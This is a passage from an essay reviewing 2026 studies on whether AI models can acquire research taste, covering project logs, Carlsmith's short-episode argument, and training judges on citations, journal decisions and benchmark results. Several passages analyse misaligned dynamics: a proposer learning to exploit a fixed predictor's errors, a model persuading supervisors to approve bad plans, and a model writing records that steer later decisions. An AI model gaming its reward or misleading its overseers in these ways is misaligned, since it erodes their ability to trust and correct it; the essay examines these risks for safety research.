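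In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how much the raw log adds. They asked a coding agent to improve a harness, the code that decides what a language model stores, retrieves and sees. The agent proposed new versions, received their scores and tried again, much as a researcher plans experiments. On a text-classification task, the median version reached 34.6% accuracy when the agent saw only the earlier code and scores. Adding model-written summaries raised this to 34.9%, while access to the full raw log raised it to 50.0%. The best version found with summaries reached 38.7%, lower than the 41.3% for the best found with only code and scores.

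The traces were too long to read at once, so the agent searched them, reading a median of 82 files per round in the most demanding setting. In one run on coding tasks, its first two proposals made things worse. It noticed that both had combined a structural fix with the same change to the prompt, suspected the prompt change, and tested the structural fixes without it. A fresh reader of the ten-trial record would have to make the same kind of inference. But scores in this setting arrive quickly and are easy to compare, so the result is better evidence about choosing experiments than about choosing questions.

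Searchable logs also help outsiders find bias. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether a piece of automated research contained one of the flaws they were studying. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

A log is only useful if readers consult it, and models often don't. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that makes decisions in a single pass, by adding a one-line summary to a log of events. Jev always identified the final state when the summary was correct, but when the summary left out the last update, Jev chose the outdated state in 61–100% of the cases that offered it, even though the log included that update. Other open models made the same mistake. Models that reason at length may do better. In the experiment by Woolford and Suzuki, 12 of the 35 agents with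 a model-written summary questioned and checked a claim in it, but the claim was nearly always a detail that a quick test could settle. They were much less likely to question the verdict that the plan was impossible.

Readers also have to know what to look for. The agents that did best in that experiment made 37 searches, 29 for exact output such as test results and eight for the design or earlier decisions. Six of these eight recovered the original plan, and five of the six agents adopted it at once and kept to it. When Woolford and Suzuki removed the instructions explaining what compaction had deleted and how to recover it, none of the agents asked about the design. So the record should state what the summary leaves out and which past decisions readers should look up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes that even a reader who finds every past attempt must still work out which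 results are out of date and which abandoned branches still matter.

### Making a billion dollars one step at a time

A fresh-context model can learn from a good record where the project stands, but something still has to make each step serve the long-term aim. In an example from Carlsmith, the supervisors do this. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year, but you don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for further steps as events unfold. The AI can find good steps, but it cares only about the reward you give it for its current proposal, and it can't seize control of that reward. If you can recognise good next steps, its best strategy is to propose steps that really lead to the billion dollars.

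The argument relies on the difference between generating a good step and verifying one. Some object that only a dangerous long-term optimiser could steer events so precisely towards an outcome that humans couldn't reach alone. Carlsmith replies that the AI does optimise towards the distant goal, but only in the form that its supervisors reward. It has no long-term goal of its own that would give it a reason to seek power.

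The theory of sequential decisions supports this up to a point. In the simpler version, where the agent can see the state of the world, the best step maximises the immediate reward plus β times the value of the position it leads to, assuming good choices afterwards. An agent that looks only one step ahead can therefore act optimally if someone supplies the right values. The supervisor in the billion-dollar example supplies them, and research taste is roughly the ability to estimate such values for research.

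The values don't have to be perfect, but small errors can add up. Kaelbling and colleagues give a bound for values calculated in repeated rounds. If another round would change each value by less than ε, choosing steps by these values does at most 2εβ/(1 − β) worse than the best policy. That is 18ε for β = 0.9 and 198ε for β = 0.99, which suits a longer project. This is a worst case, but it shows why a supervisor has to judge steps more accurately as the horizon gets longer.

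### Recognising a good step in research

A research supervisor can recognise some good steps immediately. If a model proposes repeating the Basque runs at four and eight passes, anyone with training can see why that would be useful. The supervisor can judge the design before knowing the result. The billion-dollar example seems to work for this part of research.

It works less well for choosing a question or abandoning a line of work. A sensible supervisor who read the notes in week five would have approved dropping the filter, but four months in, that decision might have turned out to be a mistake. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) labels decisions from past projects as retained, superseded or abandoned based on what happened later, which a supervisor can't know when giving the reward. The labels are also only a rough guide to quality, because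 a decision counts as retained if there is no evidence that anyone dropped it.

The supervisor could wait a few months before giving the reward, but that would train the model on a distant outcome and lose much of the safety benefit of short episodes. A supervisor who doesn't wait has to reward steps that look promising now. The model will then learn what looks promising to that supervisor, and if it also writes the project record, it controls much of the evidence. Carlsmith notes that a model which can talk its supervisors into approving bad plans will produce plans that look good and don't work, rather than plans for taking over. For most research this is a fairly mild failure that wastes time and money. It is more serious in safety research, where a convincing but wrong result could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

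The example also includes a persistent agent, the person who wants the billion dollars. That person remembers the whole year, sees which steps worked, and can become a better judge of the next one. So the example shows that a long project can do without a persistent model, but leaves open whether it also needs persistent judgment. If fresh-context models also supervise the project, they can read about past outcomes in the record, but they get better at judging steps only if someone trains them on those outcomes.

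## The case that judgment can be trained into the model between episodes

A model that has read a good record still has to judge what to do next, and training might improve that judgment. On this view, judgment accumulates in the weights between episodes, largely from the outcomes of other people's projects, so no single agent has to live through a project to acquire taste. A developer can train a model on the outcomes of several hundred thousand ideas in one run, provided that somebody recorded them, whereas a researcher sees a hundred or so in a career. In 2026 several groups tried this with citations, journal decisions and benchmark scores.

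### Citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, measured by citations. The researchers paired papers from a set of 2.1 million preprints, matching them by subfield and approximate date. They kept only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count, which left 720,341 pairs. The model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

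On 1,000 new pairs, training raised the accuracy of an open model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. The best model without this training, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81.6%. Each pair is shown in both orders and counts as correct only if the model is right both times, so guessing scores about 25%. The trained judge did just as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It also picked the higher-scored of two conference submissions 88.5% of the time, although it had never trained on peer reviews.

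Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, which proposes ideas. Given the title and abstract of a well-cited paper, this proposer writes a batch of G follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each idea with all the others. The reward for each idea is its share of wins:

r = (number of other ideas it beats) ÷ (G − 1).

After training, the proposer's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, by majority vote of three large language models. When Tong and colleagues instead trained the proposer with the same judge before the judge had been trained on citation data, it still won 73.0% of the time, so about three quarters of the improvement over an even split didn't need that data. They acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

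One objection is that citations measure popularity as well as merit, so a decent idea in a crowded field will collect more of them than an excellent one in a quiet field. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) argues that the pairs compare papers with different research goals, so a model can do well by spotting fashionable topics. Tong and colleagues' results partly answer this, because training still added 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched by topic, or by author and institution. Kale and colleagues instead trained a model to predict an idea's citation level, on a five-step scale, from the idea and the goal it serves. It predicted the exact level 48.0% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5.

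An outside test by Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) is more damaging. *IdeaReward* rewrote papers as proposals with a question, a motivation, a method and an experiment plan. In 60.6% of pairs on closely related topics, the citation-trained judge picked the proposal whose paper had more citations. On pairs of accepted and rejected conference submissions, it scored 51.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The proposals had no results section, whereas abstracts usually report some results. The judge may have learned partly to recognise a finished paper with strong results, which is little help in deciding what to start. Xin and colleagues trained their own model on 19,670 pairs that mixed reviews, citations and artificial comparisons, and it scored 72.4% on citations and 67.8% on reviews. Mixed training evidently helps, but a model that is wrong about a third of the time is still a weak guide for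 choosing a question that will occupy a team for months.

### Journal decisions

Citations also arrive years after anyone has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing, and they depend on who published it and where. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, therefore trained models on editors' decisions. They reduced each published article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, removed the methods, results and names, and labelled it with one of four tiers of journal standing. They then used supervised fine-tuning, with between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches per field, to train models to predict the tier without reasoning first. Across eight social sciences, the accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% (public administration) to 85.5% (psychology), compared with 25% for guessing.

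Gong and colleagues gave 48 editors and board members of management journals the same task as their models, which was to sort research pitches into tiers. The editors' majority verdict was right on 41.6% of the pitches that had a majority verdict, while the best trained model was right on 59.2% of all the pitches. The editors hardly agreed with one another about which tier a pitch belonged in, but a model could still learn a pattern from their profession's past decisions. Gong and colleagues describe this pattern as tacit knowledge held by the field as a whole. If they are right, the result is evidence against the claim that such knowledge has to stay with the person who acquired it, because the models learned it from examples that nobody had explained. A version trained to write out its reasoning before answering did worse, at 40.3%, as one might expect if the knowledge is hard to put into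 words.

However, the four-tier task exaggerates the benefit of training. Eleven leading general models averaged only 31.1% on it, partly because many of them put most pitches in one or two tiers. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 76.0%. Training raised GPT-4.1 to 84.3%. The general models could already rank ideas fairly well, and much of the gain from training came from learning where the field sets the cutoffs between tiers. An editor needs to know those cutoffs more than a researcher choosing between two projects does.

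Those lines also move over time. A model trained on management papers from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent papers. The older model predicted the top tier about 50% too often, because the standard for reaching it had risen. The citation judge showed no decline on newer papers, but it compared papers from the same month, so a general rise in standards would cancel out. The gap between its training and test papers was also about one year rather than five.

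Frequent retraining would shorten the lag, but not below the time papers need to collect citations. Kale and colleagues collected their citation counts in March 2026 but left out every paper published after December 2024, because newer ones had not had time to be noticed. In AI research, fifteen months is long enough for a promising method to become standard or obsolete. Gong and colleagues add that models trained on journal decisions may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant approaches. If so, they would give bad advice to a project that needs to change its question.

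### Benchmark results

Citations and journal tiers are weak evidence of whether a new idea will work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a more objective outcome, scores on public leaderboards in language processing. Given a research goal and descriptions of two methods, with the results removed, the model predicts which method scored higher. As in the citation test, an answer counts as correct only if it is right in both orders. Training on a dataset of 11,488 pairs raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.1% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

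The test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, which makes the task easier than real forecasting. On recent leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best of the other trained versions scored only 49.1%. Mule and colleagues had more success on a set of comparisons built by another group, where their best version scored 67.5% and that group's own system had scored 51.4%. The models thus learned something general, but their large lead depended on being tested on ideas from the same leaderboards as their training data.

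Training partly taught the models a shortcut, and most of them favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs. One version's justifications described a method as "more recent" even when the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods usually do win on leaderboards, so the shortcut often gives the right answer there, but it can't help a team choose between two equally new ideas.

Leaderboards, journals and citation counts also have the same bias as published papers, since they leave out most ideas that failed. Xin and colleagues included rejected submissions, but those are finished papers too. Records of decisions inside past projects, such as those in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, are less biased because they include lines of work that researchers abandoned.

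Another study suggests that choosing experiments may need less training than choosing questions. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) improved an AI agent's choices without changing any weights. The agent spends 24 hours on a machine-learning task, repeatedly rewriting its solution. At each step it drafts 15 possible changes. A "research preference model", an ordinary language model with instructions, compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The preference model receives the candidates' code and plans, along with earlier solutions and their scores.

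Over 20 tasks this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 means matching the best published result. A second version ran small trial experiments before choosing and reached 0.729. An agent that ran every candidate and kept the best, without the extra time counting against it, scored 0.748. Both versions took about 15 hours to match what the original agent achieved in 24. These gains are fairly uncertain, since a run with either version beat a run of the original agent only about 59% of the time.

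In a separate test on past choices, three leading models that only read the candidates picked the better one 65–67% of the time. With five minutes for trial experiments, accuracy rose to 78.5%, a larger gain than switching from one of these models to another would give. The Basque team could run similar trials to choose between two training runs. But it can't test in five minutes whether repeated text was the right thing to study, and trained judgment would help most with that kind of decision.

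### Rewards that arrive months later

The value of a research question may take years to emerge, so training on it seems to bring back the long horizons that developers would use short episodes to avoid. Whether it does depends on whether the model could have influenced the outcome. Tong and colleagues' judge predicts citation counts that they had collected before training began. If a is the model's answer and y is the recorded outcome, the reward is

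R = 1 if a = y, and 0 otherwise,

and y stays the same whatever the model answers. The episode, in Carlsmith's sense, lasts only as long as one answer. A judge that cared about next year's events would earn nothing extra for it, even though it is predicting the effects of papers over many years.

Suppose a developer lets a model choose a project's question in January and updates the model's weights in June according to how the project went. The episode then lasts five months, even if each session is short. The reward is Y(a), an outcome that the choice helped to cause, so training will strengthen anything that raises Y. That includes choosing better questions, but also choosing easy ones with a safe result, or writing notes that discourage the model from dropping the line of research in later sessions.

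The proposer that learns from a judge's score falls between these cases. Its reward arrives immediately and depends only on the text of the idea, so it gains nothing by influencing later events, but it can gain by writing ideas that the judge overrates. *TIGER* (2026), which trains a proposer to match one researcher's taste, guards against persuasive wording by rewriting each idea neutrally before scoring it. Rewarding ideas for apparent long-term impact is also close to Carlsmith's second route to long-term goals, which combines short episodes with distant aims. A proposer might learn only to please the judge, or it might come to want the impact itself, and the win rates that Tong and colleagues report would look the same either way.

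Even pure prediction becomes less safe once a model's forecasts guide the research that supplies its next training data. Foster and colleagues' test on past choices shows a small version of this problem. They counted a candidate as better if the solutions later built on it reached a higher score. But they point out that the original search had put more effort into candidates that scored well early, which gave those candidates more chances to succeed. If a preference model directed such a search, an idea could fail because the model predicted it would and the search therefore neglected it. Training on the result would then reward the model for a forecast it had helped make true. A developer could avoid this by using only projects in which no version of the model took part, but such projects will become scarcer as AI does more research.

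Developers can also save compute and money by rewarding models for predicted outcomes instead of real ones. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. They estimated that testing every proposal would take 25,600 training runs and cost over $16 million. Instead, they had a second model read 100 records of real experiments and predict how much each proposal would help. They used its predictions as the reward. The trained proposer, based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, did better on new tasks than GPT-6 Sol. On the larger group of tasks, its average improvement was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), compared with 6.5 for GPT-6 Sol.

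Lin and colleagues also kept correcting the predictor during training. They paused several times to run the proposals with the highest predictions and added the real results to the predictor's records. They could have beaten GPT-6 Sol without these corrections, since a proposer trained with a predictor that had 200 fixed records still averaged 14.8, but the corrections increased the gain and kept the predictor reliable. When they left the original 100 records unchanged, the predictor's accuracy at ranking two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing. The proposer had learned to suggest the changes that the predictor overrated, and one harmful change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for one family of models. With the corrections, ranking accuracy stayed above 60%, and the harmful change fell to 8% of proposals.

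Tong and colleagues' proposer had a fixed judge that was never corrected against real outcomes. The proposer could have declined in the same way without anyone noticing, because the language models that assessed its ideas may share the judge's mistakes. A remedy like Lin and colleagues' is practical when an experiment takes hours, but correcting a judge of research questions requires waiting to see how research on those questions turns out, and by then the field may have changed.

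A developer who does wait for those outcomes can use them in two ways. One is to reward the model directly for how its own choices turned out, which would stretch the episode to months or years. The other is to correct a separate predictor that scores the model's proposals, as Lin and colleagues did, which keeps each reward immediate. The model's earlier proposals still affect how the predictor scores its later ones, but the model is never rewarded for a proposal's own eventual result, so the pressure towards long-term planning should be much weaker.

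### Facts that only the project can supply

Training on other people's projects still can't supply the facts of the current one. Training on every paper about data quality might teach a model that filters often work less well than expected, but not that this team's filter failed on pages that were mostly Spanish.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such facts matter in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They asked models with fixed weights to predict the effects of untested changes in several research settings, ranging from training small models to speeding up large ones. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. The average over five settings was 0.51 when the model had no records of earlier experiments in the same setting, and 0.77 when it could read them.

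In one of these settings, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models. The weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort raised one model's score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records raised its score to 0.89 even at the lowest effort. In a separate comparison, records from other settings raised the average only from 0.63 to 0.73. At least for predicting experiments, information about the project mattered more than the choice of model.

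A developer could try to train the model on the project's own records, but one project supplies very little data. A long project may produce hundreds of experiments, but only a handful of decisions about what to study. On the larger group of tasks, Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on 300 past proposals made its suggestions worse, while letting it read the same records made them better.

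So even a model with excellent trained judgment still needs a written record. It lacks whatever the record leaves out, and it has to use the rest well. Foster and colleagues' preference models chose better when they could see more of the earlier attempts, and when their reasoning referred to more of the scores. Training might lead a model to use more of the record, but the Basque team would still have to keep the filtered pages.

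## How well models choose questions and judge proposals

A new project has no record yet, so whoever chooses its question has only general judgment and the published literature to go on. A model's choice therefore depends heavily on the taste it learned in training. The outcome of that choice takes a long time to emerge, so most researchers who test models on it have used a substitute measure, such as whether experts like the model's choices or whether other people later made similar ones.

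### Ideas that looked better on paper

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 researchers in language processing write research ideas or review them without knowing whether a person or a model was the author. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the group recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources, and compared reviewers' scores before and after. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the earlier gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

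The fall in novelty is odd, since carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. Reviewers may have mistaken unfamiliar wording for novelty, or the part that looked new may have disappeared once someone had to make the idea work. Either way, a supervisor who approves a model's proposals from the text alone is likely to overrate them.

This is the most direct evidence available because it concerns what the ideas led to, but the model is about two years out of date. The 2026 studies cover much newer models, but no one carried out the ideas in any of them.

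### A narrow range of ideas

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied the kinds of ideas models produce rather than the quality of each idea. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier papers that could have inspired it. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed a new idea. A language model then sorted the human and model ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of contribution they offered, with seven categories for each.

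The models mostly proposed to connect things. Between 47% and 64% of their ideas started from the observation that some methods or literatures were disconnected, compared with 12% of the human ideas. To compare whole distributions, Chen and colleagues calculated

D = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|,

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of human and model ideas in category c. D is the fraction of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human distribution. For the kind of gap, it was 0.35 even for the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. People more often replaced one faulty component or separated two mechanisms that others had confused. In the Basque project, a typical model idea might be to combine junk filtering with text from other languages, whereas the question about repeated text isolates a single mechanism.

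When two of the models worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, their ideas moved slightly further from the human distribution. Extended reasoning also widened the gap for one small model, Qwen3-8B, raising its share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71%. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because their ideas were unfiltered first attempts, while the human ideas had all passed peer review at leading conferences or a selective journal. Reviewers may have rejected many papers that merely combined two methods.

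In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models also neglect the null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent. They extracted the central puzzle from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked 26 models for hypotheses. Human authors had proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed one much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. The gap remained when models had access to the paper's introduction or web search. Bao and colleagues suspect that it exists partly because failed experiments and null results are scarce in training data.

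The two studies differ on reasoning, but they measured different things. Bao and colleagues measured how far apart hypotheses were in meaning and found that reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as human ones. Chen and colleagues counted types of contribution and found that reasoning narrowed the range. These findings could both be true, because ideas can cover many subjects and still make the same type of contribution.

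### Proposals compared with the papers of 2026

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' research proposals with the papers that research communities published next. Six language models searched the literature available at the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The comparison covered about 11,500 papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

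They measured overlap in citations and in ideas. For ideas, a language model reduced each abstract to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and recorded which parts matched at least one of them. Rarer matches counted for more. Each part has weight −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of human papers that match another human paper on that part. A match therefore counts 1 if half of the human papers match another on that part, and 4 if one in sixteen do.

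By this measure, the human-written 2026 papers covered only about 12% of one another's ideas, and the models' proposals covered about 2%. On average, the models reached 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on citations.

The usual group of 300 proposals has fewer chances to match than a community of several thousand papers, so Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were papers. Matching rose gently and levelled off well below the human level. Another bias remains, because a team that published in August could have read papers from that spring, while the models could read nothing later than 2025. This probably explains some of the agreement among human papers.

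The result that bears most on written records is that richer information about the field hardly mattered. In the plainest version, a model knew only which area it was working in. In the others, it received one of the following:

- a topic;
- a map of the area that listed the commonest tasks and methods and how crowded each was;
- a topic plus access to the proposals and working notes of an earlier round of models.

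Matching varied little across the four versions. The map, which gave the fullest view of the field, came last on citation matching in 19 of 24 settings. In one closer analysis, a model that could read earlier proposals covered about twice as many of the community's combinations of task and method as it did in the plainest version, but it matched only slightly more of the community's ideas. However, those earlier proposals contained no experimental results, so they did not closely resemble a project record.

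A proposal that matches no paper could still be a good idea that nobody has tried. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to score 192 documents without telling them which half were proposals and which half were 2026 papers.

| Average score (0–100) | 2026 papers | Models' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
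| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The proposals were nearly as well presented as the papers, but reviewers thought them much less likely to work. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals that resembled a 2026 paper and 26 points for those that didn't. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

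That seems right on average, with two reservations. Reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time and the papers 39% of the time, so the blinding was only partly effective. Researchers have also usually found that their method works before they describe it in a published paper, which gives the papers an advantage on expected success that has little to do with whose idea was better at the start.

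Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest ratings from reviewers (22.5 overall). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reviewers rated highest among the models, beat the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution but was among the worst at matching them. Vague proposals may match more easily. Either way, the 18% figure does not measure quality, and the blinded review is better evidence that the models' ideas were worse. None of the six was among the strongest models available in late 2026.

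### Good designs for lesser questions

Political scientists Andy Hall and Andy Myers tested stronger models in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026). They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former advisor. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals blind with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

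Older models tended to suggest comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which rarely isolates the effect of the policy. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's more than half the time, because they look for natural experiments, in which circumstances assign people or places to a policy almost at random. Yang Liang (2026) reports in DoNews that GPT-6.2 Astra's designs won 93% of the time.

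The models did much worse on the importance of the question. According to Yang, no OpenAI model won even half of its comparisons, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was significantly better than Snyder. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on questions than some weaker models. So designing a study and choosing what to study seem to be separate abilities, as Jaffe and Sherburn's division of taste suggests. On Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, which covers only experiments, the best model beat the human experts.

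The standard was severe because Snyder's papers were the successes of a career of several decades, while each model's proposals included all 15 of its attempts. Hall and Myers also report that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about the quality of questions. They wonder whether this quality is partly a "relational good", which people value because another person made it. But the graders did not know who had written what, so that could explain the result only if they often guessed who had. Every model would have won about half of its comparisons if the graders had chosen at random, so scores well below half suggest that at least some of the human or AI graders shared a preference.

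Zhong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. The models matched the problems and motivations in human papers far more often than the approaches, and the researchers conclude that models can identify what to work on but not how to work on it. But human papers also match each other more often on problems than on approaches, because an approach is more specific. A model can also design a convincing study that differs from the one a particular research community chose. Hall and Myers asked graders which design was better, which is closer to what a research team wants to know. On their evidence, the strongest models are worse at choosing questions than at designing studies, at least in one branch of political science.

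### Judging proposals

A model whose ideas are mostly ordinary could still direct research if it could recognize its few good ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on proposals for AI safety research. Since nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, it measured how often a model prefers the same proposal as an experienced researcher.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research needs, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. To get labels that other researchers would accept, four of the ten scored each set of three, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. When working alone, they agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance.

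Discussion raised agreement only when the researcher also reported strong confidence. In those cases, researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. Averaging two partners' original scores brought no improvement, so the conversation must have contributed to the gain. The most common source of disagreement (23%) was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In other disagreements, one person had misread the proposal (17%) or did not know about earlier work (9%).

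Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart after discussion. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the other 18 models agreed with 41% to 59%.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be 10 points too high or too low. The 19 models averaged 52%, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60%. Fable 5 was probably doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, and reached 69% on pairs of proposals written for different research needs. The human figure is also uncertain, because one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without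 those four proposals, human agreement falls to about 70%, while Fable 5 scores 62%.

When two proposals addressed the same research need, models tended to choose the one that answered it more literally, although they were instructed not to. This weakness seems fairly easy to correct, since hiding the need raised the accuracy of five leading models on such pairs by an average of 17 points. That is a large effect, but it comes from only 18 pairs.

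The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the proposals were about 280 words long. The models worked from the same texts, usually wrote a few thousand tokens at most, and had nobody to discuss the proposals with. In this test, models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt sure of their answers. The test provides no evidence that models do worse than a researcher working alone, and it doesn't show how either would do with a week to look into an idea.

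Baig and colleagues also tested something close to a written record of taste. They gave models the full text of other proposals with the researchers' scores and comments, then asked them to judge new ones. Compared with the scoring instructions alone, this raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66%, left Fable 5 about the same and lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Changes of this size could be noise, but the models' explanations were not encouraging. The models often relied on which techniques a researcher seemed to like instead of working out why the researcher thought a project would matter.

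Larger samples also show that untrained models judge ideas poorly. Bao and colleagues asked preprint authors to rate hypotheses that models had generated from their own work, and 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. When three language models from 2025 rated the same hypotheses, the correlation between their scores and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 on any measure. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The models also rated model-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. A group of models that proposes and judges its own research could therefore rate that research more and more favorably over time.

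Training on the scientists' ratings helped. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained this way picked, 69% of the time, the hypothesis that a biologist had rated more novel, and 67% of the time the one rated more probable. They compare this with reviewers of conference papers, who agree with each other only 61% of the time, but the comparison is loose because those reviewers were judging whole papers by different authors. Still, as with the journal editors Gong and colleagues studied, a model could learn a pattern from experts who often disagree.

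### What agreement with people measures

If experts agree so little, a low score might mean that a model has different taste, or even better taste. A simple calculation shows when this excuse works. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, a researcher picks it with probability q, a model picks it with probability m, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then agree with probability

A = qm + (1 − q)(1 − m).

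If researchers' mistakes are unrelated, two equally good researchers who agree 77% of the time are each right about 87% of the time. A perfect model would then agree with their labels 87% of the time, and a model that agrees 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time. Under this assumption, better taste would raise a model's score, and Fable 5's taste really is worse than the researchers'.

The excuse works only if the experts make the same mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and they gave much more weight to whether an idea was probably true than to whether it was novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the models' ideas, even when they rated those ideas as highly as other scientists did. All the scientists knew that the ideas came from AI.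 A model might score lower because it lacks these habits.

Comparing models' choices with what people published has the same problem as training models on citations, because both reward fashion as well as merit. *TastyBench* (2025), an early test, found that models were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but its creators suspected that the measure itself was flawed.

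Agreement mostly measures whether a model could stand in for the experts a laboratory already has. That is useful to a laboratory that wants more of the same judgment, but it is weak evidence about which questions would have proved fruitful. The overall picture is still fairly convincing because the different measures have different faults. Si and colleagues found a disadvantage after people had carried out the ideas, Zhong and colleagues found one in expected success, and Hall and Myers found one in importance. Prejudice or fashion is unlikely to explain all three.

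### Whether fresh contexts are to blame

None of these studies compares a fresh-context model with a persistent agent. The models had no experience of a continuing project, so a gap between them and people could come from that lack of experience or from a weakness the models would have even with it.

The researchers in *TASTE* did better than the models, even though they had not worked on any of the projects they were judging and, much like a fresh-context model, were reading each short proposal for the first time. Their advantage must have come from the discussion or from what they already knew about the field, rather than from remembering the project. A developer could in principle train that knowledge into a model's weights. The improvement that Bao and colleagues got from training on expert ratings fits this explanation.

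The comparison with the 2026 papers is harder to interpret, because many of them presumably grew out of years of work by their authors. Those authors knew which earlier attempts had failed and had data that nobody else had seen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their study, noting that real researchers draw on failed attempts and long-term agendas as well as the literature. Some of the human lead in these two studies may therefore come from long experience with a project, which is the advantage that supporters of persistent agents expect them to have.

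Adding text about the field made little difference in any of these studies, whether the text was a map of the area, fuller summaries of related papers or a paper's introduction. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs only a longer reading list to choose good questions. It is only weak evidence against the usefulness of project records, because they contain the results of a team's own experiments, and that kind of information improved models' predictions in the study by Wang and colleagues.

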